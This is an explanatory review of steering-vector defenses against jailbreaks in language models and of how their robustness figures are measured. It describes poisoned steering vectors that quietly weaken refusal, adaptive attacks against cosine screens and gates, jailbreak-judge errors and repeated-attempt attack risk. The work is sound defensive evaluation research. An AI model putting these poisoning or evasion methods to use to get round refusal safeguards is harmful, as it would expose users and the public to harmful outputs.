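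The researchers tested four style changes on each of two models. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. The poisoned vectors still changed the style about as well as the clean ones, so a developer who tried them on ordinary requests would probably notice nothing wrong. Recomputing a vector from the texts wouldn't help, because the attacker changed the texts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for suspicious texts, it flagged only 17 of 960.

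Checking the vector's direction works better. A developer can compute a refusal direction from trusted prompts and remove the component along that direction from the downloaded vector. On average, this eliminated 82% of the increase in harmful compliance and had little effect on the style change.

A developer can also reject any vector that points too far away from refusal. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this cosine screen against an attacker who knew the limit, using the lowercase vector on Llama-3.1-8B. Without a limit, the attack succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector. When the vector's cosine with the anti-refusal direction was capped at 0.10, success fell to 5.7%, so the attack kept only about 3% of its gain over the clean vector.

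This is encouraging, but it comes from one setting, and looser limits may be less safe than they appear. With a limit of 0.30, the search reached a cosine of only 0.21 and succeeded 8.3% of the time. The same search had reached 0.48 without a limit, so a better search might get closer to 0.30 and do more damage. In another setting, a poisoned vector with an average cosine of about 0.22 raised harmful compliance by at least 19 points.

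The cosine also doesn't measure the size of the push. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 pushes as far from refusal as a vector of length 5 with a cosine of 0.2. If the attacker also recommends the strength, the developer should check the size of the component along the refusal direction as well as the angle. A vector could also weaken refusal through a direction the developer didn't measure, since refusal depends on more than one.

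A vector can weaken refusal even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues built vectors from harmless data, as a developer might, to make models more compliant or better at producing JSON. Their attacker saw only the model's replies and knew nothing about the steering. Both kinds of vector made jailbreaks succeed more often, in some cases close to 99% of the time. The cosine screen should easily catch the compliance vector, which is a refusal vector with the sign reversed. The JSON vector has no obvious link to refusal, so a developer needs to test it by sending harmful requests and jailbreaks to the steered model.

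## What a reported robustness figure measures

Most of these tests produce a single percentage, which can depend as much on how it is measured as on the defense. For example, Bosco and Srinivasan's main result is that their gate cut prefix-injection success on Falcon-Mamba from 98.0% to 5.0%. They put 200 harmful requests into one jailbreak template, let the steered model write up to 64 tokens in reply to each, and used Llama Guard 3 to label the replies. It labeled 10 of them unsafe, which gives the 5.0%. A different judge, longer replies or a second attempt could each have changed that figure for the same defense.

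### Two judges, two conclusions

Bosco and Srinivasan's judges disagreed most on the Mistral-7B test in which suffixes were optimized through the always-on vector and then tried on the gated model. The table shows success rates on 100 requests.

| Suffix and model | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suffix, no defense | 41% | 16% |
| Ordinary suffix, gated | 18% | 5% |
| Gate-aware suffix, no defense | 42% | 16% |
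| Gate-aware suffix, gated | 44% | 12% |

The gate had no effect against the gate-aware suffixes according to Llama Guard, but it stopped a quarter of them according to ShieldGemma, a difference of only four requests.

Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the 44% to the forced opening, "Sure, here is", which Llama Guard can count as compliance even when a refusal follows. They trust ShieldGemma more because, by their description, it evaluates the whole response.

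This is plausible but probably not the full explanation. The judges were already 26 points apart on the gate-aware suffixes without any steering, and 32 points apart with the gate. When two people labeled a sample of Falcon-Mamba answers, ShieldGemma missed 10 that both considered harmful, while Llama Guard missed none and wrongly flagged 5. ShieldGemma may therefore be too lenient here. The true rate could be between 12% and 44%, and having people read the 100 answers would settle it.

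Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

measured success = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures it counts as successes. In the paper's example, two systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two systems.

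The same thing can happen when comparing a model with and without steering, because steering changes how the model writes, which may change the judge's error rates. A drop measured with the same judge is fully reliable only if the judge makes the same errors on steered and unsteered text.

False positives matter most when a defense works well, because few attacks really succeed. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. The best one, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on another. On the second dataset, which contains no outright refusals, the precision and F1 score of JailbreakBench's judge imply a false positive rate of about 12%. A defense that stopped every attack with similarly evasive answers could therefore have a reported attack success rate of about 12%.

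Judges may do worse on unfamiliar attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that many perform close to random guessing when the attack or the target model changes, and that adjusting the threshold doesn't fix this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

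Attacks on agents are easier to score because a program can check what the agent did. Russinovich uses such a program for CounterSteer, but still has to define success. One definition counts any case where the agent performs the injected action, while a stricter one requires the attacker's exact text. None of the 2,052 replayed contest attacks succeeded under the stricter definition, but an agent that followed an injection and reworded the message would have counted as safe.

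### Broken text that counts as success

Steering a model too strongly can make it produce gibberish, which a judge may count as compliance. This happened with the version of CAST that Bosco and Srinivasan built as a baseline, which used a refusal direction measured in the residual stream.

| Attack on Falcon-Mamba | Success, their gate | Success, CAST baseline | Coherent answers, CAST baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
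| Prefix injection | 5.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Persona role-play | 30.0% | 100% | 7.0% |
| Fictional framing | 16.5% | 100% | 11.0% |

The baseline appears to have failed completely when incoherent answers count as successful attacks. If an answer must be both harmful and coherent to count, the success rates against the baseline are those in the last column, and two of the three are lower than the gate's scores. The exact comparison depends on how many of the gate's harmful answers were coherent. Gibberish is of little use to an attacker, though no developer would want to ship a model that produces it.

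The baseline's 100% also depends on the steering strength. At half that strength, prefix injection succeeded 41.0% of the time, which is still much worse than the gate's 5.0%.

Reporting coherence separately lets a reader work out how many answers were both harmful and coherent. If a judge counts a share A of answers as successes and a share C are coherent, the share that are both is between

max(0, A + C − 1) and min(A, C)

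For Mistral at a strength of 3, where A was 78% and C was 89%, this gives between 67% and 78%.

Coherence also needs a definition. Bosco and Srinivasan use two automatic checks. One looks for a single token repeated too often and can miss a repeated phrase, which the other usually catches. The two checks agreed on 88.1% of 750 answers. In the human-labeled sample, of the 67 answers the judge counted as successes, both labelers called only 4 incoherent.

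An agent can also look secure because it has stopped doing anything. Russinovich compares how often the agent takes no action with the defense and without it, and rejects settings that get a low attack success rate through inaction.

### What happens after 64 tokens

A test that stops at 64 tokens, or about 50 English words, can miss a model that starts with a refusal and then complies. When Bosco and Srinivasan examined 200 steered answers to role-play attacks, 169 opened with a disclaimer and 28 visibly turned back toward compliance.

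They reran the Falcon-Mamba test with 256 tokens. The table gives attack success, followed by the share of answers that were coherent.

| Steering strength | Prefix injection | Persona role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% / 99.5% | 82.5% / 100% |
| 2 | 98.0% / 99.5% | 91.5% / 98.5% |
| 4 (chosen at 64 tokens) | 17.5% / 10.5% | 55.0% / 23.5% |
| 6 | 48.5% / 0% | 60.5% / 0% |

At a strength of 4, prefix injection's success rate rose from 5.0% at 64 tokens to 17.5% with longer answers. At most 10.5% of the longer answers were both coherent and harmful, and the true share could be zero. The attacker may have gained little from them, but the model was no longer giving proper refusals.

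None of the tested strengths gave a model that both resisted the attacks and wrote coherently for 256 tokens. This is a serious problem for a defense meant for real use, and the 5.0% figure doesn't reflect it. The detector doesn't have this problem because it produces its result before the answer begins.

### The rule that steering has to beat

A developer who already has a detector can skip the steering and return a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. Bosco and Srinivasan compared this rule with their gate, using the same detector and threshold.

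| System | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Gated steering | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

This comparison was scored by looking for refusal phrases, a method that usually makes steering results less trustworthy. But when 50 of the gate's answers were regenerated and also scored with Llama Guard, the two methods agreed on every one.

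Returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires is always at least as secure as steering with the same detector, because a steered model may still comply. A prompt that evades the detector reaches the same undefended model in both systems.

Steering could still be better for users if it let the model answer harmless requests that the detector wrongly flags. If the detector flags a share f of harmless requests and the steered model answers a share u of those, steering prevents the refusal of f·u of all harmless requests. In this test f was 21% and u was about 6%, so steering prevented the refusal of just over 1%. To use steering, the developer has to tune its strength and accept the trouble with longer answers.

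Conditional steering therefore has to beat this rule to justify the extra work, and it can only do so by giving better responses. One possible reply is that steering allows something between a full answer and a flat refusal. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, use two vectors to make the model refuse and then explain why or suggest a safe alternative. The strengths change as the model writes:

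refusal strength = R·(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = S·(1 + √(i/T))

Here R and S are the starting strengths, i is the number of tokens written so far, and T is the maximum length. A quarter of the way to that maximum, the refusal push has fallen by half and the push toward alternatives has risen by half. This shift is an advantage over a canned message, especially when the detector has flagged a harmless request.

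Kwon and colleagues built the second vector using a system prompt that asked the model to refuse briefly, explain why and suggest a safe alternative. A developer could instead add that instruction whenever the detector fires, although the model would then have to process the prompt again. Graded steering should have to outperform this method too.

The push toward refusal may also fade, since Bosco and Srinivasan's steered models tended to go back to complying later in the answer. ALTSTEER's gate averages, across layers, the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and a refusal vector. HiddenDetect used almost the same score, and an adaptive attack got past it 96% of the time on Llama-2-7B.

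Kwon and colleagues do measure unsafe answers, but their "leakage rate" is the percentage of unsafe answers among only the responses that offer an alternative. If 60 of 100 responses offer one and 3 of those 60 are unsafe, leakage is 5%, no matter how many of the other 40 simply comply. Readers also need the refusal rate to interpret this figure.

### How much zero successes prove

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, and a result of zero can hide it. The usual 95% interval for a success rate p measured on n attempts is p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). When p is zero, the interval has no width, which would mean that a dozen failed attacks prove a defense perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also prefers Wilson's for yes-or-no results. With z = 1.96, the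 Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies both formulas to two of CounterSteer's results against GCG.

| Result | Success rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 24.2% |
| 2 of 52 | 3.8% | −1.4% to 9.1% | 1.1% to 13.0% |

The test with two successes is better evidence of robustness than the test with none, because it rules out true success rates much above 13%, while the test with none is compatible with a rate of 24%. After n attacks with no successes, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which falls to 5% at 73 attacks and to 1% at about 380.

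These intervals assume that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if many of them reuse the same few requests or topics. In a separate experiment, Bosco and Srinivasan measured how much a harm detector improved when they transferred its direction from another model. Their 120 measurements came from only eight categories of harm. Treating the categories, rather than the measurements, as independent made the interval about three times as wide.

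Wilson intervals also can't correct for a judge's bias. The interval is 7.0% to 19.8% for ShieldGemma's 12% and 34.7% to 53.8% for Llama Guard's 44%, and the true rate may lie outside both.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can still mean that a persistent attacker will probably succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

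1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. But an average of 2% can also come from a few requests that nearly always work and many that never do.

| How the average of 2% arises | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 87% |
| Chances vary smoothly (a Beta(1, 49) distribution) | 67% |
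| Half have a 4% chance, half have none | 49% |
| One in 50 always works, the rest never do | 2% |

For a given average success rate, differences between requests can only lower the result. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a Beta distribution, as in the second row. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a Beta distribution didn't fit its data, because some requests worked on nearly every attempt while many never worked in 100 attempts. An evaluator therefore needs success rates for individual requests to predict the effect of more attempts.

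Tries also aren't independent if the attacker learns from each refusal and does better on later attempts, in which case the total could exceed 87%. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help if the model always picks its most likely next token, as it did in Bosco and Srinivasan's tests. But most chat services choose tokens partly at random, so each repeat gives the attacker another chance.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition alone by sending Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once according to the search for refusal phrases, but only half did according to the stricter language model judge. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would mark at least one of 100 safe answers as a success 63% of the time.

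An attack that uses many attempts should have to outperform sampling the unmodified prompt the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per unmodified prompt from Llama 2 with very random settings. For 83% of prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, also with about 50 attempts but with a different judge. Some of the prompts were fairly harmless, which probably raised both figures.

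*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, rather than if at least one does. At a 90% success rate per attempt, an attack would succeed ten times in a row on only 35% of requests, but at least once on almost all of them. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, while the at-least-once rate is more useful to a defender when a single harmful answer can cause damage.

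### What the steering papers report

Papers on steering defenses differ in what they count and in what they report alongside it.

| Study | What it counts | Useful context it gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 (CAST) | Prompts refused | Over-refusal, with and without the gate | An attack designed to evade the gate |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 (ASTRA) | Successful jailbreaks and toxicity | Adapted and unadapted attacks at four limits on pixel changes | Whether the images weakened the steering or overpowered it |
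| Sheng and colleagues, 2025 (AlphaSteer) | Attacks stopped | The same attack on an undefended model, with final losses | An attack that directly rewards a weaker push |
| Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026 | Answers a judge calls unsafe | Several judges, coherence, Wilson intervals and the fixed-refusal rule | Success over repeated attempts, and long answers on Mistral |
| Russinovich, 2026 (CounterSteer) | Injected actions performed | A programmed check, Wilson intervals, token limits and a test for inaction | Results of the automated rewriting attack beyond six rounds |
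| Kwon and colleagues, 2026 (ALTSTEER) | Refusals and safe alternatives | Separate rates for refusing and for offering an alternative | Harmful answers without an alternative, in the leakage rate |

Bosco and Srinivasan's paper has the most visible problems partly because it reports the most. It would look stronger if it gave only the 5.0% figure, although the defense would be the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that evaluators often can't correct a flawed comparison afterward unless they kept detailed records. For a steering defense, those records should include every answer, its request and attempt number, and whether the gate fired. Another researcher could then apply a different judge, remove the gibberish, or replace each flagged answer with a fixed refusal without rerunning the attack.
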